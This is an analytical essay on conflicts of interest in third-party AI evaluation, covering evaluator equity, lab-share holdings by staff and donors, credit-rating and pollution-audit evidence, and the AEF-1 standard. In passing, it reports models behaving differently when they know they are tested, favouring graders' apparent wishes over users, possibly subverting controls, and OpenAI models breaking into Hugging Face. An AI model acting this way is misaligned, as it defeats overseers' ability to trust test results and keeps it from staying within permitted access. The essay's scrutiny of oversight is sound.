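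Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is no real check on the company. Gyges argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has close social ties to the people it judges. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to lab employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges notes that accountants generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated.

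This criticism is fair about METR's authority, but it is weaker evidence about METR's honesty. An evaluator that Anthropic can dismiss at any time may still publish things Anthropic doesn't want published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR published this disagreement while its staff had privileged access to Anthropic.

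The prospect of a job at a lab may be a stronger influence than access or friendship. Because labs pay so much more than evaluators, a METR researcher who hopes to join OpenAI one day has far more to gain from its good opinion than the holder of 0.5% in the example would lose from one cancelled contract. Shares in the evaluator could help a little by giving staff a reason to stay. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods, which in other industries limit how soon people may move between an inspector and a company it inspects.

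### Labs as possible buyers

Staff who hold shares in an evaluator face a temptation that a nonprofit's staff do not, which is to favour labs that might buy the company. Shares in a small private company usually pay off when someone buys it, and the labs are among the most likely buyers of an evaluator.

OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of the four organizations for its pilots. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, believing it could be more valuable on its own. A researcher who owned 0.25% of a company sold for $5 billion would receive $12.5 million. The prospect of such a sale could affect researchers' judgement much more than a $4 million contract does, because those with shares might not want to offend a possible buyer. A lab could try to hire a nonprofit's staff, but it could not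 offer to buy their shares, because a nonprofit has none.

Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners did not want a sale at any price. Leniency would also do less harm than usual, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The problem would be more serious if a lab were considering buying an evaluator whose reports on it are meant to reassure the public.

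A large, diversified evaluator can also give its staff shares with almost no effect on how they judge one client. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is a listed company with revenue of roughly $70 billion a year. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. An employee with $200,000 of Accenture stock might lose $600 if Anthropic left.

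Accenture has a different conflict. No other organization uses Anthropic's coding tool on a larger scale, and Accenture presumably wants to stay on good terms with its supplier. Anthropic acknowledged that paying its own evaluator was awkward. It said the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, but that neither source existed yet.

### Moody's before and after its stock listing

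Credit rating provides the closest evidence on how ownership affects judgement. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Investors rely on these ratings much as the public relies on an evaluator's report.

Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, examined whether it then gave more favorable ratings to the borrowers who paid it. They measured the gap between Moody's ratings and S&P's before and after the listing, because a change in Moody's ratings alone could have reflected bonds in general becoming safer or riskier. S&P served as the baseline because it belonged to a listed company throughout.

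As a hypothetical example, if Moody's had rated bonds an average of 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) lower than S&P before 2000 and 0.1 notches lower afterwards, the estimated effect of the listing would be 0.2 notches in the borrowers' favor. Anything that changed both agencies' ratings equally would cancel out.

The study found that after the listing, Moody's ratings became significantly more favorable relative to S&P's, both for ordinary corporate bonds and for structured finance (securities that bundle many loans together). The shift was greater where Moody's had more to gain, as with large bond issuers. The study found little sign that the more favorable ratings were more accurate at predicting defaults.

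Borrowers paid for ratings both before and after 2000, so the way Moody's earned its money cannot explain the change. That makes the study more relevant to shares than most research on auditors. However, Moody's already had shareholders before 2000, as a division of the listed company Dun & Bradstreet. Its own listing tied managers' stock to the ratings business alone and exposed Moody's to investors who wanted that business to grow. Apollo went from having no shares to having some, which is a bigger step in one way. But its shares do not trade on an exchange, so its staff cannot check a daily price to see how much a report has lowered their value.

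Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou returned to Moody's in *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings* (2017). Between 2001 and 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned nearly a quarter of the agency, and both also had large investments in companies that Moody's rated. Again using S&P as the benchmark, the researchers found that Moody's rated companies more favorably when these two shareholders had important stakes in them.

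This danger is separate from that of losing a client, because an evaluator could refuse all payment from a lab and still have a large investor who owns part of that lab. The study measured ratings rather than conversations, so it does not show whether anyone at Moody's was consciously trying to please its owners. An evaluator should find out what else its investors own before accepting their money.

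### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on biased inspection tested the effect of who pays the inspector, not who owns the inspector's firm. The law in Gujarat, India, requires many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe an alternative they tested with the state's environmental regulator.

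The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, selected by lottery, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a friendly one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
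- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors' readings were suspiciously often just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one. The factories responded by polluting less.

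A lottery decided which factories changed systems, and each auditing firm had the same owners whether or not it reported truthfully, so the auditors' ownership could not have caused the difference. The experiment suggests that an evaluator can become badly biased without issuing shares to its staff, simply because the organization it inspects chooses and pays it. A nonprofit that lived on fees from labs would have the same problem, so METR's refusal of payment for its evaluations may protect it more than its charitable status does.

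The Gujarat experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed to the improvement. That matters for AI, where labs have adopted hardly any of them. Even METR, which apparently takes no fee, works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Nobody assigns evaluators to labs at random or routinely sends a second team to repeat their measurements. The repeat visits in Gujarat correspond to the chance of exposure in the earlier example, because an auditor who knows that someone else may measure the same chimney next week has a much better reason to protect their reputation.

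A chimney is also easier to check than a model. Technicians in Gujarat could measure dust with standard equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Labs and evaluators have not agreed on a limit for deceptive behavior, and two careful teams may get different results from the same model. Evaluators therefore have more room to be lenient than Gujarat's auditors had, and those falsely accused of leniency will find it harder to clear themselves.

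### The record of AI evaluators so far

No published study or documented case shows that an AI evaluator judged a lab leniently because the evaluator's staff owned shares in it. This is only mildly reassuring, since hardly anyone has had the chance to look. Apollo has been a company for less than a year, and its reports on the OpenAI pilot have not yet appeared.

Apollo's publications do not read like the work of a firm anxious to please. In joint research, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust. A more awkward finding was that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favor what their graders seem to want over what users ask for.

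In early December Apollo quarrelled with OpenAI in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a mischaracterization. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed that Meinke had tried to sway its decisions before the talks with Apollo were over.

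Meinke made the complaint less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, when most of the work was still to come. This is evidence against the view that shareholders will avoid offending a big client. It also fits the argument that a company will protect its reputation, because an evaluator that accepted poor access without complaint would take the blame if it later missed something.

But complaining about access differs from reporting bad results, because deeper access serves both Apollo's commercial interest and the public's. It means better research and probably larger contracts. Those interests could conflict when Apollo has to decide how strongly to word an uncertain finding about OpenAI's models, and outsiders will see only the wording it chose.

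Researchers could in principle copy the Moody's study by taking models that both Apollo and a nonprofit had tested and checking whether Apollo's verdicts became milder relative to the nonprofit's after January 2026. At present there are too few such models, and the evaluators run different tests on them. OpenAI could make the comparison easier by giving Apollo and METR the same claim to assess with the same evidence. Their current assignments nearly overlap. Apollo is asking whether training encouraged models to subvert their controls, and METR is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. One disagreement would prove little, but if Apollo's verdict were milder in nine cases out of ten, there would be reason to suspect that equity was influencing its judgement.

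## Lab shares held by evaluators, safety staff and donors

Staff at a nonprofit evaluator can't own shares in it, but they can own shares in the lab they evaluate, even if the evaluator has no paying clients. Researchers who leave a lab usually keep their vested shares, and charity law doesn't require them to sell. Donors may also hold lab shares, which creates a weaker conflict of interest even where the staff own none.

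### Cash pay for risk evaluators inside labs

This conflict of interest is most direct for people who judge risk from inside a lab, because the lab pays them partly in its own shares. In 2024, AI safety researchers debated a proposal that labs pay these people in cash instead.

At AI labs, even the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build or release receive much of their pay in equity. Those shares would probably lose value if the lab stopped building and releasing models, so the people whose job is to warn that a model is unsafe could lose huge sums by doing it. A lab could avoid this by paying them in cash.

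Before its listing, Anthropic had an average of $6.1 million per employee in share units that it had not yet recorded as a cost. A risk evaluator holding that amount would lose about $305,000 if a warning lowered the share price by 5%. A warning that delayed one model by a few weeks would probably lower the price by much less, but one that kept the lab from releasing anything for a year could lower it by much more.

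The best objection to cash pay came from a commenter who nevertheless supported it. The commenter argued that someone who loses a lot of money by raising the alarm is more believable, because people rarely give up their own money over a danger they doubt. The commenter also argued that evaluators who are paid like everyone else seem like ordinary colleagues, so the rest of the company is more likely to accept a costly decision from them than from people who seem to belong to a rival "AI safety" tribe.

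Paying evaluators in lab shares can make their warnings more credible but lead them to miss more dangerous models. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash warns about 90 of these but also raises 270 false alarms, so 25% of its warnings are correct. An evaluator paid in shares is more reluctant to speak up, and warns about 60 dangerous models and 90 safe ones. 40% of its warnings are correct, but it misses 40 dangerous models instead of 10.

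| | Paid in cash | Paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that get a warning | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Safe models that get a warning | 270 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 25% | 40% |
| Chance that a model without a warning is dangerous | 1.6% | 4.7% |

The shareholder's warnings are more credible because they are rarer, but some of the warnings the shareholder withholds would have been correct. The shareholder's silence is also about three times as worrying as the cash-paid evaluator's. Shares could still be the better choice if the lab's leaders ignored any warning with less than a 30% chance of being right, since the cash-paid evaluator's warnings would then have no effect. The commenter thought a key question was how much of the problem comes from evaluators keeping quiet and how much from companies not listening.

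Another commenter replied that, ideally, an evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company then does what it had already committed to do at that level of risk. If the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money the warning cost, the commenter argued, the company's system for managing risk is broken. The first commenter agreed, but did not expect any lab to have a working system and thought it tricky to choose the right actions in advance.

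Whether shares work as a signal also depends on the audience. In the later debate over Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, one participant argued that they work only inside a company, where an employee can urge colleagues to accept a delay even though it will hurt everyone's shares, including the employee's own. Outsiders struggle to tell what is good for a lab's share price, and many already believe that talk of extinction is marketing. They are more likely to trust someone with no shares, or someone like Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his had vested.

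The proposal's critics also worried about cost. One estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for a thousand employees would cost about $600 million a year in cash. Others answered that only a small fraction of these employees evaluate risk, and that OpenAI could probably raise another $600 million a year.

 

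Replacing evaluators' share pay with cash would cost a lab little if few people counted as evaluators. At Anthropic, for example, replacing the recorded share pay of 100 risk evaluators would cost about $80 million a year, less than 2% of the share pay it records for all its staff. Anthropic would also keep the shares it would have given them, which it can sell to the public now that it is listed.

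Deciding who counts as a risk evaluator is harder. The critic who mentioned the cost accepted that the group was small, but said that a lab would have to define it clearly and that people might then hesitate to move into such a job. The lab's leaders are also the most influential judges of risk. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83. Paying testers in cash solves only the smaller part of the problem if a founder with $20 billion in shares decides what to do about their findings.

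### Joe Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to take lab shares himself. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and came to lead a team studying how dangerous advanced AI might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced on 3 November that he had left the previous Friday. He would start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design the document setting out the character and values of its AI model, Claude.

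The person who made the cash proposal asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity, and wrote that someone who evaluates Claude's character should first make sure they won't lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that further training or deployment is unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said it could bias his judgement and give him a financial interest in decisions that were good for shareholders but bad for the world. Refusing the equity would go far towards solving this, though a salary can also make people reluctant to upset their employer. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, and he also valued security, freedom to choose later jobs, money for his own projects and being able to help his family.

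Carlsmith provisionally planned to accept the shares, keep discussing the matter with colleagues and friends, and sell the shares or give them up if he changed his mind. He also meant to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares fell. If the six-month wait that applied to Coxon also applied to him, his first shares vested around May 2026. He noted that he would have a conflict of interest even before then, because he would receive shares by staying.

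Carlsmith separated several policies that people tend to run together:

- A lab could pay all its employees in cash.
- It could pay only safety staff in cash, while keeping their total pay level with everyone else's.
- It could pay safety staff substantially less than their colleagues.
- Without any change by the lab, other people could pressure safety staff to give up their equity voluntarily.

He warned that lower pay would make safety jobs less attractive than work on making models more capable. This would matter most for strong researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money, a group he thought was growing. At Anthropic's recorded average, a safety researcher who gave up shares without compensation would earn $800,000 a year less than a colleague who kept them. A lab that did this would recreate within its own staff the pay gap that exists between labs and nonprofits.

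His warning is a good reason not to ask safety staff to give up their shares for nothing, but it is a weak objection to the original proposal, which would replace the shares with cash. Staff who expect the share price to rise could use the cash to buy Anthropic's listed shares, so the company would have to forbid that too.

Another Anthropic employee more firmly defended keeping their shares. They had signed a legally binding pledge to give half to charity, and said they had hardly ever thought about the shares' value when arguing internally for commercially costly decisions. Their friends, colleagues and stable, high-status job seemed to influence them much more. They guessed that living in Berkeley rather than San Francisco shapes a person's views on AI far more than equity does.

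A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so never having thought about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical. The argument about friends is also an odd defense of shares. If staff already face strong social pressure to agree with the company, adding a financial reason seems unwise, and a lab has much more control over how it pays them than over whom they spend time with.

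### Beth Barnes's sale of her OpenAI shares

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a comment that she had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before to minimize any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. The comment appears to date from 2024, which would put the sale in 2023, the year after she left OpenAI.

She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell. It also did not let her donate the shares, put them in a donor-advised fund (an account that holds money for later gifts to charity) or give them to another employee. Instead, in September 2021, while still at OpenAI, she signed a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any equity she had in the company.

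Selling lab shares removes a financial conflict of interest that pledging them to charity only reduces. Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million in lab shares and has pledged 80% of them. If a harsh report lowers the price by 10%, the evaluator loses $20,000 instead of $100,000, and the charities lose the other $80,000. An evaluator who cares about those charities still has a reason to hope that the price stays up. If the shares had all been sold before the report, neither the evaluator nor the charities would lose anything.

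Barnes's case also shows that shares in a private lab can give the lab some power over people who have left. When she resigned, she signed a secret agreement that included a promise not to disparage OpenAI. She was fairly sure she had never considered that the company might take back her equity or stop her from selling it. OpenAI later emailed her that it would release her from the promise, though under the agreement's terms only a document signed by both sides could change it.

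She did not think fear of losing money had affected her decisions. In her experience, three other things did more to stop researchers from criticizing labs over safety: confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal ways of making life harder for critics or their colleagues, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. All three would remain if every evaluator sold their lab shares. This is one person's account, but she had held the shares and given them up, so she had little reason to play down their influence.

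### Holden Karnofsky's disclosures about his wife's stake

Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, has disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and one of its co-founders. Selling was therefore not entirely his decision. In 2024, when he left Open Philanthropy to work on AI policy, a reader suggested that he might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about it.

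Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell her whole stake, and that the decision was hers. Her shares carried important voting rights, so giving them all up could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also thought selling would make little difference, since nobody would consider him impartial about the company while he was married to its president. His new job gave him no authority over grants. He asked people to judge his arguments on their merits and decide for themselves how much the conflict should count.

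Karnofsky added that he would pause AI development worldwide if he could, and that almost everything he advocated would either lower the value of the shares or not affect it. He did not expect this to reassure everyone. He has since joined Anthropic.

The point about voting rights has become much weaker. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, under the structure Anthropic planned for its listing, a co-founder who retains 2% of the shares held at that time keeps a say over the founders' controlling vote. Amodei could therefore give away 98% of her stake without losing that say.

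All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the listing document. If Amodei still holds 240 million shares and keeps her pledge, about $16 billion at the listing price will go to charity and $4 billion will remain. A 10% fall in the price would then cost her household about $400 million, which would hardly change its daily life. The causes she chose to support would lose $1.6 billion, which may matter more to her.

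### Donors whose wealth comes from labs

The Anthropic employee who defended keeping equity argued that their own shares hardly changed their altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues with far more shares planned to support similar causes. By this argument, someone with no shares would have about 99% of the same incentive. If that is right, it applies equally to a researcher at a nonprofit who hopes that Anthropic's wealth will pay for safety work.

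The employee wrote that Anthropic matches gifts by relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and gifts by later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares could give $5 million, and Anthropic would add $15 million. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the resulting charge in Anthropic's accounts as a non-cash expense, which suggests that the company pays the match in shares. If so, a 10% fall in the share price before the charities sell would cost the employee $500,000 on the shares they kept and the charities $2 million.

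The couple who have given the most to AI safety nonprofits, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also invested early in Anthropic. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving and give through their foundation, Good Ventures. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it is unclear whether Good Ventures holds the shares. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* values the stake at $500 million when they moved it. It is now worth billions of dollars.

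The transfer removed the couple's personal interest in the share price but not their charitable interest. Their public statements do not suggest that they want to protect that interest. On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz said they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A grantee who wanted to please him would have little reason to treat Anthropic leniently.

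Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of labs is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the amount of scrutiny will rise and fall with the labs' share prices. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

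Anthropic has also created a fund that may give to nonprofits. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company is committing 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If Anthropic's value rose from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion and the board added the 2%, the fund would grow from $50 billion to $105 billion. A nonprofit that relied on the fund would have a stronger interest in Anthropic's growth than an ordinary shareholder. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so an evaluator that refuses money from labs would have to refuse this money too.

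These shareholdings complicate the advice to stay a nonprofit and pay higher salaries. Only very rich donors could fund cash raises of several hundred thousand dollars a year per researcher, and much of the new donor money comes from lab shares. A nonprofit that offers higher salaries instead of equity may therefore end up paying them with money from its donors' lab shares.

### The criticism of METR's funding

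METR is the obvious test of whether donors' stakes in labs matter, because it works inside Anthropic but takes no fees from labs. The supporters it lists include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute, pooled funds such as Longview's, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which labs sell access to their models.

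METR probably gave up a lot of money by refusing donations from lab employees, who were about to become some of the richest potential donors in the field. Its earlier policy, which Barnes described in the fundraising note, already excluded senior decision-makers and kept lab employees' gifts below half of METR's funding. The newer rule on METR's donation page also covers gifts made at employees' direction, but does not seem to cover gifts from labs' investors or former employees.

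Gyges's first objection is that refusing cash does not make METR independent while it accepts free tokens, which are the labs' main product and would cost METR millions of dollars to replace. This is fair for the tokens METR uses in its own research and engineering, which are closer to a subsidy. The tokens used for testing are easier to defend, because nobody can test a model without running it, and a carmaker that supplies a car for a crash test has not bribed the tester. METR could pay for the tokens it uses in its own work and accept free ones only for testing.

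Gyges also traces donors' money to METR through other organizations. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded while Karnofsky worked there. METR appears to have mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR but admits having no proof. People have also moved between Open Philanthropy and METR. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known forecast of AI progress at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff.

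Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar case against the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that includes METR. He argues that billionaires invest in labs and fund charities, the charities create supposedly independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators belonged to a group called "Cleaner Futures". He also uses METR's own test against it. METR asks its staff whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

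METR's list of supporters, which includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, somewhat supports this argument. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as another participant. Tallinn is the main funder of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. It is not public how many Anthropic shares either man still owns. Bak-Coleman complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the forum's standard for independent evaluations lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed.

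In a social media post, Bass (2026) claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock and that METR is therefore on Anthropic's payroll. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and the conclusion would not follow from it. METR does not name Good Ventures among its supporters, and it does name several large funders with no obvious tie to Anthropic. Even a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares would not be a payment from Anthropic.

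METR's conduct is some evidence against the critics. It published its disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. An organization that wanted to protect its donors' shares would have had a strong reason to wait. But METR also wrote that it still considered the catastrophic risk low, which would have reassured investors, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether a stricter evaluator would have reached a harsher conclusion.

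### How a donor's stake differs from a personal one

The critics seldom estimate how much a donor's shares could cost the people who write the reports. Suppose a nonprofit evaluator has 45 staff and a budget of $20 million, half of it from a foundation that holds all its wealth in one lab's shares. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 5% and the foundation cuts its grants by the same proportion, the evaluator loses $500,000, or 2.5% of its budget, and dismisses one person. If losing a job costs an employee $50,000, as in the earlier example, each employee's expected loss is about $1,100. A colleague who owns $1 million in the lab's shares would lose $50,000.

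A donor's stake therefore gives staff little reason to soften an ordinary report. It gives them more reason to avoid conclusions that could ruin a lab or halt the whole industry. If the lab's shares fell by 90%, the same evaluator would lose $9 million a year, nearly half its budget, and many similar organizations would be in financial trouble at the same time. Any bias from lab wealth is more likely to affect whether safety nonprofits call for a long pause than how they describe a test result.

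Staff members' lab shares also call for different remedies than donors' lab shares. A staff member can sell the shares or stay away from evaluations of that lab, and a colleague without shares can do the work. Recusal doesn't help when one donor funds the whole organization, and a second opinion is less useful if it comes from another organization with the same donor.

Personal interests deserve more of the attention that critics give to donors, including interests in shares a person does not yet own. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, which METR disclosed. At Anthropic's recorded average, the job would pay about $800,000 a year in shares, hundreds of times the $1,100 in the example. Receiving those shares depends on the goodwill of the company under assessment.

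Ties through marriage are harder to classify. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, but its board members do not own that stake, so this marriage, unlike Karnofsky's, is a personal tie that does not involve a personal fortune.

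Donors can reduce their conflict of interest by selling their lab shares and investing the money elsewhere before they fund evaluators. This was difficult while Anthropic was private, but has become much easier since November. It helps less if they buy a broad stock market fund, since AI companies make up a large part of the market. Government money avoids the problem more fully, and METR already has some from Britain and the European Union. However, a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed also has an interest in the labs' success.

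## Ownership rules for evaluators and pay without ordinary shares

Evaluators' published rules on conflicts of interest deal mainly with shares in labs and hardly mention shares in the evaluator itself. US rules for auditors and credit rating agencies also let staff own part of the firm they work for, but they limit how much influence any one client can have over the firm. An evaluator can pay its staff without ordinary shares, but most of the alternatives either close little of the pay gap or recreate the conflict of interest in another form.

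### The policies of Apollo, METR and Transluce

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes part of the organization's internal policy. Apollo made four promises:

- It will not accept work if the pay depends on the result.
- Apart from its fees, it will not take grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
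- It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organization away from the evaluation of that organization.
- It will not accept work that would misrepresent its research.

None of these covers shares in Apollo, which had no shares at the time and announced its change to a company two months later. Apollo may have an unpublished rule about staff shares. But the recusal rule as it stands would not work for them. A researcher who owns shares in Apollo and none in OpenAI has no financial interest in OpenAI in the usual sense, even if losing OpenAI as a client would cost her a lot. If Apollo did count that as an interest, it would have to recuse every shareholder on its staff.

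The promise about investments stops OpenAI from buying new shares in Apollo, but it may not stop a takeover, in which the buyer pays Apollo's shareholders rather than Apollo. It also allows investment from a large shareholder of OpenAI, the kind of tie that was associated with milder ratings at Moody's.

Apollo wants labs to pay a fair market price for evaluations until the field finds a better arrangement. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment from labs. It also now refuses donations from lab employees, which it previously capped at half its funding.

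Transluce, the nonprofit that is conducting a six-week assessment of OpenAI, still accepts such gifts and publishes the amounts. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, OpenAI employees supplied 6% of its revenue in 2025 and Anthropic employees 32%, all as unconditional gifts. The total of 38% would have been within METR's old limit. Because Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival, any bias from these gifts would probably make Transluce harsher on OpenAI. Bias would be a greater worry if Transluce assessed Anthropic.

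Transluce's recusal rule is more exact than the one Apollo published. It covers interests that staff hold through a spouse or dependent, but only "significant" ones, a term the policy does not define. Transluce also promises that the organization itself will not hold shares in AI developers. This matters because rich donors may give a nonprofit lab shares, and if it keeps them, it has the same interest in their price as the donor had. The published percentages count only donors who worked at a lab when they gave, so they would leave out a gift from someone who had resigned the day before.

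METR makes a general promise to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. This is looser than a ban, and its value depends on how much METR chooses to disclose.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

METR and Transluce also use a common standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so the evaluators wrote their own rules. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 answers a checklist of questions in its report and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

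The clause that comes closest to addressing shares in evaluators forbids a lab from exercising organizational or financial control over the evaluator assessing it. A lab that owned 10% of an evaluator would probably not control it, but the other shareholders might still hope that the lab would buy the rest.

Bak-Coleman points out that the clause does not cover control by a lab's competitors. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose for one of its pilots in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, OpenAI has more reason than the public to worry about the investment.

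His criticism of the employment question is more serious. The checklist covers only people who work for the lab or a direct competitor while evaluating the lab. METR therefore answered "No" in its October assessment of Anthropic, despite the job talks it disclosed in the same assessment. The answer was accurate, but a less candid evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

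The question also doesn't cover former jobs. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's checklist did not show Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI. The scientific journal *PNAS* requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Evaluators could easily adopt a similar disclosure rule. A rule that kept recent lab employees off the work would be much harder to adopt, because labs employ most of the people who can do it. If METR barred staff from evaluating a former employer for 48 months, Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in 2026, could not work on Google's models until 2030. Former employment is also a poor predictor of leniency. Bak-Coleman names Page Hedley, who now runs the evaluation group Guidelight, as an example of evaluators' ties to industry. Hedley once advised OpenAI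 on policy and ethics, but was also the lead author of an April 2025 open letter that asked two state attorneys general to block OpenAI's restructuring.

To show how much the checklist could miss, Bak-Coleman invents a brother and sister who start a lab with their father's money. The brother gives the sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the lab, she offers him a job there at four times his salary. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. The job talks at METR show that part of this far-fetched story can happen.

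AEF-1 has a general clause that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which on an honest reading includes job offers and siblings. The standard also sets only minimum conditions, and an evaluator's own policy can go further. These points answer the charge that AEF-1 permits concealment, but not Bak-Coleman's practical complaint that people disclose only what they are specifically asked about. It would be easy to add specific questions about recent jobs, job talks, close relatives and donors' stakes.

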